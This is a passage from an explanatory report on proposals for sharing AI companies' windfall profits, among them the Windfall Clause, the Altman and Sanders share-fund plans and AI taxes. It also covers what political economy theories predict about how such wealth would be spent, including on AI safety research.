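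It also misses most of the present windfall, which is share value rather than profit. A company would owe nothing until it earned more than $120 billion in a year, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value instead, which managers would find harder to understate. However, a company could then owe money in a year without profit. They also suggest paying in shares, much as Anthropic's growth rule allows, or capping investors' returns, as OpenAI once did.

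### Is the contract legal, and could anyone enforce it?

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts give directors wide freedom to donate but expect gifts to be reasonable. Judges use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case on this point, the court accepted a gift that the two sides valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income. A gift of 8.5% would be within the 10% limit, and the Clause would require gifts above that limit only when profit passed about 1.9% of world output, or $2.3 trillion.

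O'Keefe and colleagues mainly rely on a different argument, that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million, and by 2013 he had made $5.3 billion from them before tax. A salary that large would have been absurd in 2005, but the options were a reasonable gamble. Shareholders would also normally have only three years after the signing to sue.

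This argument is convincing for a small company that is unlikely to earn a windfall. It is weaker for a company that investors already value at more than $1 trillion, because the expected cost is no longer small. A public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could also cite its stated public purpose to defend such a contract. No court has ruled on one.

Enforcing the commitment might be harder than winning in court, because a company that earned 2% of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth. It could try to bribe officials, pressure judges or outspend any charity that sued it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the recipients' legal costs, grant them part ownership and share access to any AI system that would give it an advantage in litigation. These measures would help only as long as the courts worked and the company obeyed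 their rulings.

A company might also try to move its profit out of the contract's reach. The contract can cover all its subsidiaries, so shifting profit between them would achieve nothing. The company can't legally pay the money to shareholders first, because dividends must come from what remains after its debts. If it sold its AI business to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

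Reinvestment is harder to deal with because AI developers can spend almost any surplus on training the next model, which lowers their reported profit. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to be able to reinvest prudently without a penalty, but they leave the accounting rules for later. A signatory could therefore grow for many years and make its shareholders rich through a rising share price without ever owing anything.

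### Who would hand out the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that improve people's lives most. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

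Equal shares are the easiest to defend politically but would be small. $171 billion divided among 8.2 billion people is about $21 each. The expert fund could do far more good per dollar, but only if people trusted the experts. The proposed safeguards include requiring several managers to approve each grant, limiting how much any one country can receive, and giving a third party a contractual right to sue the managers for misusing the money.

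All three sketches are global, which is the Clause's main advantage over a tax. A government that taxes an AI company will spend most of the money on its own citizens, even though people everywhere bear the risks. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim the Clause should replace taxation, and would let a well-designed global tax supersede it.

### Could it make the race more dangerous?

Supporters hope that sharing the profits would also make AI safer, because companies would have less reason to cut corners to win the race. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a response to the proposal, argues that it could instead intensify the race. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without the Clause, 10% of the profit is theirs. If the company gives away half its profit and the chief executive chooses the causes, they keep 5% and direct another 50% to their political and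 charitable aims. This would give someone who cares more about influence than personal wealth a stronger incentive to win. Rivals would also be more afraid of losing, because a competitor with opposing politics could spend trillions on causes they hate.

The behaviour of AI founders gives this argument some support. Anthropic's founders and Elon Musk have been more willing to give up money than power. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth but arranged to keep a majority of the votes, and Musk's promised gifts of SpaceX shares hardly reduce his control.

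Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, using a mathematical model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

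How much safety the leader can afford depends on its lead over the next company and on what the model calls enmity. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster: 0 means no worse than winning oneself, and 1 means as bad as a disaster. If the companies know each other's capabilities:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. A larger lead or less enmity would make the race safer.

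The Clause works by lowering enmity, because losing is less painful if the winner must spend part of the prize on causes the loser also values. If the winner gives away a share τ, and d measures how bad the companies consider those causes on the same scale from 0 to 1:

enmity with the Clause = enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

For example, let τ be 0.5 and d be 0.2, so both companies value the donations at 80% of the prize itself. Enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both companies' expected payoffs rise, the winner's from 0.40 to 0.65 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.47. The winner gives up half the prize but is much more likely to survive and keep the rest.

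Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally, which the objection disputes. Suppose we change the model so that the winner chooses the causes and values them as highly as profit, while the rival's enmity is 0.5 for the half the winner keeps and 0.8 for the half it gives away. The rival's average enmity is then 0.65, compared with 0.5 without a Clause.

| Share of the prize given away | Recipients | Enmity | Chance of avoiding disaster |
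|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 40% |
| 8.5% | Causes both companies value | 0.47 | 43% |
| 50% | Causes both companies value | 0.28 | 72% |
| About 65% | Causes both companies value | 0.20 | 100% |
| 50% | The winner's causes, which the rival dislikes | 0.65 | 31% |

The model and the objection are compatible because a Clause with agreed recipients makes the race safer, while one that leaves the choice to the winner can make it more dangerous. The response itself suggests naming the recipients in advance. A commenter pointed out that the sketches by O'Keefe and colleagues already give the money to bodies outside the company's control. The author replied that management would still have great discretion in setting up such a body.

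The second row of the table is a problem for supporters, because the illustrative schedule takes only 8.5% of a $2 trillion profit, which barely changes the risk. In the model, companies that sign before they know who is ahead must pledge the entire prize to guarantee safety. Bova and colleagues find that, in a typical race between two companies, the companies would still want to make this pledge if they considered the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. This limit rises with more competitors, because the race is more dangerous and each company is less likely to win.

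These results also depend on every competitor signing. Bova and colleagues design the contract to take effect only when all have joined, which protects signatories from being undercut but lets one refusal stop the plan. A company with a lead large enough to be fully safe without the contract has no reason to join. Bova and colleagues also assume that companies can judge the risk of disaster correctly, and their model has not been tested against real companies' behaviour.

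No major AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023 the response's author knew of no company that had made a similar promise and backed it with a legally binding trust. OpenAI came closest with its profit cap, which it has since abandoned.

### Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50%

Because companies haven't volunteered their future profits, the debate in 2026 moved to their shares. A fund that holds shares benefits as soon as their value rises, even if the company hasn't made a profit yet.

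Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report of 2 July that Sam Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to a US public fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had been discussing the idea with the White House for over a year and might itself give between 1% and 5%. The companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reported that the plan was at an early stage and would probably need approval from Congress.

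A 5% stake in each of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would be worth about $206 billion in total, at valuations of $850 billion, $1.5 trillion and $1.77 trillion respectively. That is about $600 for each US resident, or $30 a year if the fund paid out 5% annually. Anthropic was reportedly not taking part in talks about giving the government equity.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time tax on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. The companies would pay it by transferring half of their stock to a fund. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), Sanders estimates that the fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. If the companies grew, the gains would pay for education, housing and health care.

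The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the cash payments would use up the entire dividend, so public services would get money only if share prices rose. Sanders told AP that the public wouldn't lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". Taxpayers would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but if the shares lost half their value, the yearly payment would fall to about $515.

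The fund would also need cash, and since companies that make losses rarely pay dividends, it would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year, its stake would shrink from 50% of the companies to about 30% in ten years. Larger cash payments would make the public give up the control that Sanders wants it to have sooner.

The threshold would also give companies near it a strong reason to hold back sales or split up. A company whose AI sales grew from $199 million to $200 million would owe half its stock, whereas the Windfall Clause claims a share that rises gradually with profit. O'Keefe and colleagues also warned that companies could challenge a government acquisition of shares as a seizure of property that requires compensation. These questions may never reach a court, since TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually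 no chance of passing, and it had not advanced by early July.

### Trump's partnership and the tax proposals

President Trump showed interest in public stakes before either proposal was complete. In early June he told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public, making the public a partner in those companies. Thubron (2026) reported in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that officials had discussed this with companies, which would give the shares voluntarily. The government had already acquired almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel by converting $11.1 billion of subsidies into stock, but took no board seats.

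Trump named no percentage or total sum, and his officials disagreed about where the shares should go. TAG24 relayed a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Musk has promised gifts of SpaceX shares that follow Bessent's model, but without any government stake.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called instead for a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs to the technology. A levy on profit would raise little now, for the same reason the Windfall Clause would. A tax on the use of AI could raise money immediately. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, for example, but 5% of its revenue was about $850 million. Customers, including hospitals and schools as well as large companies, would probably pay part of such a tax through higher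 prices.

A tax on sales would also leave out the compute that companies use for their own research, which is most of Anthropic's total compute. A tax on chip-hours would cover it, and lawmakers could exempt safety research to make it cheaper than other work. But they would first have to decide how to treat training runs that mix safety with other work, which make safety compute hard to measure.

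| Proposal | Source of the money | Estimated sum | Beneficiaries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Company profits above 0.1% of world output | $171 billion a year from a profit of $2 trillion | People worldwide | No known signatory |
| Altman | 5% of leading AI companies' shares, as gifts | About $206 billion from three companies | The US public | In early talks, July 2026 |
| Sanders | Half of the companies' shares, as a tax | $7 trillion | All Americans | Introduced in June 2026, not advanced by July |
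| Trump | Shares given voluntarily | None announced | The US public, possibly children first | Under discussion, June 2026 |
| Warren | A levy on AI companies | None reported | Displaced workers | Proposed |

### What the proposals leave for safety research

None of the five proposals is reported to reserve money for safety research. The Windfall Clause comes closest, since the 2019 paper *The Windfall Clause* calls for particular attention to harms from the AI that produced the profit. Its longer successor focuses mostly on unemployment and inequality. A global fund could choose to pay for safety research, but the large payments would begin only after a company had built AI valuable enough to earn more than 1% of world output. Research on how to build such a system safely would have been needed years earlier.

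Public share funds could pay sooner, and a small part of their income would be enough to support safety work. One per cent of the yearly dividend Sanders proposes would be $3.5 billion, almost twice the $1.85 billion that the main safety funders expected to give in 2026. Setting it aside would cost each American about $10 a year. One per cent of a 5% payout from Altman's fund would be only about $100 million, but it would still be useful and wouldn't depend on wealthy donors.

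Once people expect cash payments, as they do in Alaska, it is hard to divert the money, so any share for safety research would have to be in the law from the start.

### Would a state that owns AI shares regulate less strictly?

Critics of Trump's plan warn that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also stressed the risks of state ownership, according to Investor.bg's Bulgarian report *Тръмп даде сигнал за интерес на правителството към собственост в АІ компании*. A safety rule that delayed new models and lowered AI share prices by 5% would cost Sanders's fund $350 billion, as much as a year of payments to the public. The same fall would cost Altman's fund about $10 billion.

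The government already has a financial interest in AI companies through taxation. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, it loses 21 cents for every dollar a rule cuts from taxable profit. Owning 5% of the company would raise this to about 25 cents, because the government would also lose its share of the after-tax profit. Owning half would raise it to about 60 cents. By this measure, Altman's plan would change the government's incentives only slightly, and Sanders's would change them a lot.

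The best evidence on state ownership comes from other industries. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke federal clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. A passive minority stake in an AI company should have a weaker effect, because those utilities belonged entirely to public bodies, often local ones, and their customers would have paid any fines. But the study is a reason to take the critics seriously.

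Sanders expects ownership to make companies safer. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that harm the public. A shareholder with half the votes could delay a dangerous model without a new law. But a president who opposed AI regulation could nominate commissioners who agreed. Half the shares also may not carry half the votes. If SpaceX gave the fund new shares with one vote each, the fund would have about 15% of the votes, and Musk would keep roughly 70%.

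A government could get the money without the conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and investing the proceeds in many industries. Norway's oil fund holds no more than 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24. OpenAI's April 2026 proposal also describes a fund with diversified, long-term assets, which would include both companies that develop AI and companies that adopt it. Each sale would reduce the government's reason to protect AI companies, but it would also reduce the public's share of any later windfall.

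## What decides where the money goes

The table compares the main cases by who chose how to use the money, how firm the commitment was, how fast the money moved and where it went. Most cases involve a windfall, but Apollo does not.

| Case | Who decided | How binding | How fast | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie and Rockefeller | The donors and trustees they chose | Final once given | About $890 million in their lifetimes | Mostly public goods, some prestige |
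| Norway's oil fund | Parliament | A guideline that a majority can drop | 2.7% of the fund planned for 2026 | Public services, with the rest saved |
| Alaska's oil fund | Voters, then legislators | The constitution protects the principal but not the dividend | Up to 5% of the fund a year | Public services and cash for residents |
| Saudi Arabia's NEOM | The crown prince | Not binding | More than $50 billion by January 2026 | Mostly prestige |
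| Apollo | Kennedy and Congress | Yearly budgets | $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973 | Mostly prestige, some public goods |
| OpenAI Foundation | A board that largely overlaps with OpenAI's | Charitable use only, but no payout rule | 0.6% of assets approved, April to December 2026 | Mostly jobs and health, with an unknown part for safety |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | The company can redirect it | No timetable | $200 million promised for work on jobs |
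| Anthropic's founders | Each founder | A pledge they can withdraw | No deadline | Not yet known |
| SpaceX | Musk | Not binding | $19.6 billion of capital spending in one quarter | 84% reinvested in AI |
| Musk Foundation | Musk | Charitable use only, with a payout rule | Almost $400 million in 2025 | Mostly his own school project |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Zuckerberg and Chan | They can redirect it | About $4 billion for basic science in ten years | Mostly public goods |
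| OpenAI's safety compute | OpenAI's managers | A public promise | Reportedly 1% to 2% of compute, not 20% | Mostly reinvestment |
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff and main donors | Final once granted | Over $1 billion expected for AI safety work in 2026 | Safety, global health and other causes |

Rules in these cases affected the pace of spending more than its purpose. Norway's guideline limits what parliament withdraws each year but leaves it free to choose between hospitals and roads. The Musk Foundation has to use its money for charity, and most of its recent grants went to Musk's own school project. No rule requires Coefficient Giving to fund AI safety, yet it gives more to that field than any other funder. Four explanations from political science and economics make different predictions about how people use this freedom.

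### Leaders who need few supporters

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in a 2003 book, assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. According to Harvard Growth Lab's recorded talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the leader has to pay this coalition just enough that its members wouldn't gain by switching to a rival.

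MIT OpenCourseWare teaches the theory using a leader who can spend a fixed budget on programmes for everyone or on payments to people with political influence. Suppose the budget is 100, and spending it on a public good would provide a benefit worth 5 to each person in the country. If the leader has 10 essential supporters, they can receive 10 each, so they prefer the payments. With 50 supporters, the payments fall to 2 each and the supporters prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to them when there are 20 supporters. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good would be worth 5,000 in total, but the leader with 10 supporters would still choose payments worth 100.

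In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked for this pattern within one country. They compared districts by the number of supporters the president needed there. Districts with small coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with large coalitions got better access to health care and more homes with electricity. The result depends partly on counting roads as private goods, although anyone can drive on most roads.

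The theory's logic is also open to dispute. The political scientists Arena and Nicoletti show that the theory doesn't clearly predict public goods in more inclusive countries unless the model adds assumptions that the basic theory doesn't justify. They think leaders there may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit a whole group but exclude outsiders.

Norway and Saudi Arabia broadly fit the theory. A Norwegian government needs the support of a large part of the electorate and spends its oil money on services for everyone, while the Saudi crown prince depends on a much smaller group that includes the royal family. But The Line, NEOM's planned skyscraper city, was neither a direct payment to that group nor something most Saudis could use. Alaska fits only partly, because its politicians answer to the whole electorate, as Norway's do, but pay out some of the money in cash.

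Founders are harder for the theory to explain. Musk holds enough votes at SpaceX to need no coalition, and Zuckerberg and Chan need none because they own the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The theory implies that all three would keep the money for themselves or their allies, yet Zuckerberg and Chan have paid for scientific data that anyone can use.

The theory helps explain why governments neglect safety research. Much of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote. If each of the 50 supporters in the example valued a safety programme at 1, they would prefer the cash payment of 2, even if the programme were worth far more to the world. Consistent with the theory, none of the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies is reported to reserve money for safety.

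### Projects that only one politician would keep open

Theories in which leaders buy support have trouble explaining wasteful projects, because cash would please supporters more cheaply. Robinson and Torvik (2017) try to explain such projects in *White Elephants*. They define a white elephant as an investment that costs society more than it yields, and give examples that officials knew were bad. In Zambia, a state company built a battery factory in Mansa after its own study had found that the site would be uneconomic. Planners in Ghana wanted to send hides more than 500 miles south to a tannery, the leather 200 miles back north to a shoe factory, and the shoes 200 miles south to customers.

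Robinson and Torvik argue that such projects win votes because they are wasteful. In their model, two politicians representing different regions compete in an election. Neither can credibly promise cash to voters, since the winner would rather keep the money. The incumbent can build a factory in his region before the election, but whoever wins decides whether to keep it open.

A profitable factory wins the incumbent no votes, because his rival would also keep it open to collect the profit. Suppose instead that a factory costs 50 to build and, after the election, loses 10 but raises his supporters' income by 30. Building it and keeping it open leaves the country 30 worse off. If the incumbent values each unit of his supporters' income at half a unit of his own, keeping the factory open is worth 15 to him and costs him 10, so he would keep it open. His rival cares only about the loss and would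 close it. The supporters therefore lose 30 if the incumbent is defeated, which gives them a reason to vote for him.

Whether he builds it depends on how much he gains from holding office. If the factory raises his chance of winning from 50% to 56% and office is worth 1,000 to him, the extra six points are worth 60, which is more than the factory costs. If office is worth 500, the same six points are worth only 30. Oil revenue makes office more valuable, so the model predicts more white elephants in oil states. It predicts fewer in countries that are rich because their workers are productive, since taking those workers away from other jobs is expensive.

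Some evidence supports the assumption that new leaders drop their predecessors' projects. After Daniel arap Moi succeeded Jomo Kenyatta as president of Kenya, the share of road spending in Kenyatta's home provinces fell from 44% to 28% within a year and later to 16%. The share in Moi's provinces rose from 32% to 67%.

The model explains few of the cases in the table. Saudi Arabia has no national election in which The Line could win votes. Apollo brought contracts to many states, but it wasn't a project that only Kennedy's party would continue, since President Nixon, from the opposing party, kept it going through the first landing. Musk's planned Mars city fits the model better. Another chief executive would probably cancel it, so investors who want a city on Mars have a reason to keep him. But he controls enough votes not to need their support.

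Robinson and Torvik offer their model as an alternative to the common view that rulers build white elephants out of megalomania. Megalomania is still a plausible explanation for The Line.

### Giving to be seen

Economists' standard model of charity assumes that a donor's satisfaction depends on two things:

satisfaction = u(x, G)

Here x is the donor's own consumption and G is the total that everyone gives to the cause. The donor doesn't care who provides the money. If others already give $10 billion, a gift of $1 million raises G by only 0.01%, so most people do better by keeping the $1 million and enjoying what others pay for. *A Signaling Explanation for Charity* (Glazer and Konrad, 2008) points out that, under this model, only the very rich would give in a large economy and gifts would be a negligible share of total income, but in fact many people of ordinary means give to charity.

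Glazer and Konrad suggest that people also give to show others how wealthy they are. A gift then benefits the donor even if it adds almost nothing to the cause, as long as other people can see it. The theory predicts that donors will prefer public gifts to anonymous ones. It also predicts that donors will keep giving when the government pays for the same cause, whereas in the standard model public money largely replaces private gifts.

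Several cases fit the view that donors give partly for prestige. Carnegie funded libraries that bore his name and casts of dinosaur skeletons. Musk promised shares to American children the day after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation won attention for a $25 billion commitment long before it had paid a twentieth of it.

The richest founders don't need gifts to prove their wealth, since stock market filings and newspaper rankings already show it. They are more likely to want to appear generous, or to win the goodwill of regulators and customers. Some gifts don't fit this explanation either. Rockefeller left his name off the University of Chicago, and Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit whose name is not public.

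If donors give to be seen, safety research is at a disadvantage. A library is visible for a century, but nobody sees an accident that research prevented. Mathematical proofs also attract more attention than safety tests. Among people who worry about AI, however, a large grant for alignment research may bring more respect than a new museum wing, so the same motive can help safety there.

### When personal wants run out

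A simpler explanation is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, and a tenth adds very little. The satisfaction from helping others may fall more slowly, because there is always another sick child to treat. Once they have nearly everything they want, even people who care only slightly about others should start to give money away.

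Suppose a person gets √x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on themselves, and 0.001 units from each dollar they give away. The next dollar of personal spending adds 1 ÷ (2√x), which falls to 0.001 when x reaches $250,000. This person would spend the first $250,000 on themselves and give away the rest. With $1 million they would give away 75%, and with $1 billion they would give away 99.975%. Someone who valued giving a tenth as much would keep the first $25 million, but would still give away 97.5% of $1 billion.

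Actual billionaires give far less. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion and their donations at about $50 billion a year. That is 0.3% of their wealth, less than the 1.2% a year that the head of GiveDirectly considers usual for the very rich. If the wealth earns 5% a year after inflation, they give away about 6% of that income. Forethought also finds very little correlation between people's wealth and the share of it they give.

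Carnegie gave away about nine-tenths of his fortune, which roughly fits the satiation argument. Musk has not, probably because some wants have no limit. Someone who wants to lead the AI industry or settle Mars can always use another data centre or rocket. The desire for control may also have no limit, and Anthropic's founders kept control when they pledged their shares.

Satiation can therefore explain why a surplus exists, but who benefits from it depends on what else the owner wants. At OpenAI, compute that the safety team had expected to receive went to products and new models, whereas Coefficient's donors had already decided they wanted to reduce risks from AI.

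### The intelligence curse

Most governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this reason. If AI systems did most of the work, states would rely on taxes from AI companies and companies would no longer need employees, so neither would gain much by investing in people.

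Suppose schooling costs the state 100 and raises what people earn over their lives by 400. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 120, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the pupils gains by paying for it. If AI takes over most jobs and the same schooling raises earnings by only 100, the state gets back 30 and loses 70. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine expect the state would have little reason to pay them.

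They compare AI wealth to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable natural resources to stay poor and badly governed. They think AI could be worse in two ways. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, but AI revenue might not. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom every ruler has needed so far. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument. It notes that citizens now pay the state's taxes and staff its security forces and legal system. If AI did all of this, people would lose much of the leverage that supports democracy.

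Selectorate theory leads to the same concern. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied leaders who face a threat of revolution. These leaders can restrict freedoms that help opponents organise, such as free assembly, or try to satisfy people with more public goods. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks, because the source of a state's revenue doesn't explain how well its people live. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine credit Norway's established democracy, and cite a study in which most countries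 became less democratic after oil discoveries but well-established democracies did not. If AI has the same effect, the danger is greatest in countries that are already autocratic or have weak democracies.

Autocracies also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2024) argues that oil-rich rulers provide generous welfare when they face movements that could overthrow them. Its evidence is a case study of Oman in the 1960s and 1970s and worldwide statistical comparisons.

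Drago and Laine reply that rulers who make concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would make revolts easier to suppress. Their fear is reasonable, but it is based on a forecast about technology rather than on the history of oil states.

Researchers also disagree about the resource curse itself. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) counts hundreds of studies since 2001 on its political effects. Some political scientists believe that oil's apparent worldwide effect comes mainly from particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa. Supporters of the AI comparison sometimes overstate their case. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

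*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that if AI makes the economy more productive, governments can collect more tax without raising rates and spend it on schools, courts and research. Governments could then afford more public goods, but Drago and Laine ask whether they would still want to provide them. Voters can insist that they do as long as elections decide who governs. Pessimists answer that elections themselves may depend on rulers needing ordinary people as workers and soldiers.

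No state yet depends on AI for most of its revenue, so nobody can test the argument directly. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats extreme concentration of wealth and the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says an abundant world with more freedom than ever is also possible. *Position* therefore recommends passing AI taxes early, while governments still need their citizens enough to spend the money on them.

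### Would far greater wealth be enough?

The satiation argument becomes more important if AI makes people vastly richer. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-term future could be, considers a world in which the main decision-makers are millions or even billions of times richer than people today. If they had no wish to spend more on themselves beyond any ordinary level, almost all their wealth would be left for other purposes, and a slight concern for others might be enough to decide how it is spent.

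Forethought accepts part of this argument and expects altruistic spending to grow as a share of the total. It doubts that most resources would be spent altruistically, because other wants can also grow without limit. Some people might want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others might want more monuments than a rival has, and only one of them could have the most, however rich both became. People's ideals may also conflict. Two donors who give away everything do little for each other's aims if one wants to fill space with happy people and the other wants to leave it untouched.

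Trade could reduce these conflicts. For example, a majority that cares little about the welfare of conscious computer programs might agree to treat them well in return for a small payment from a minority that cares a great deal. Forethought considers such bargains the most likely route to a very good future. They would fail if a few people held all the power, since the minority with the better values might then have nothing to offer. Threats could also undermine them. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who love animals pay.

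William MacAskill, who co-wrote the series, once put the expected value of the future at less than 1% of what it could be, assuming humanity survives. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The figures are personal judgements, and some readers are less hopeful. One argued in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that people who can redesign themselves and their descendants will become so different from us that we should expect their future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, replied that the series left out bad futures to keep its argument focused, not because he thought them very unlikely.

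Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that cooperation may matter more than generosity. In its example, people can spend $100 trillion on basic needs, on private projects that nobody else values, or on a shared good that everyone values a little. A dollar for a private project is worth 0.025 to its owner, while a dollar for the shared good is worth 5 trillionths to each person. Basic needs follow the same √x rule as above.

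| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with a binding agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement makes everyone in the table better off without making them less selfish. Each person who pays a dollar gets 10 billion dollars' worth of the shared good, because everyone else pays too. They value that at 0.05, twice as much as a dollar for their own project. But each person would do better still if only the others paid, so the agreement needs enforcement. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can collect taxes.

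The result depends on how much more people give when their money achieves more, and on whom they want to benefit. People today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. If that habit continues, an agreement that makes shared goods effectively cheaper won't increase spending on them. People may also cooperate within smaller groups. A nationalist who values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a benefit to the world would rather cooperate with 1 billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. The US proposals for sharing AI wealth, which would mainly benefit Americans, fit this pattern.

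Spreading wealth can even reduce spending on shared goods if people don't cooperate. Suppose everyone would keep $1 million for themselves and give away the rest. A single owner of Musk's $812 billion fortune would give away almost all of it. If 812,000 people split it equally, they would keep everything, and a shared good such as safety research would get nothing unless they had agreed beforehand to pay for it.
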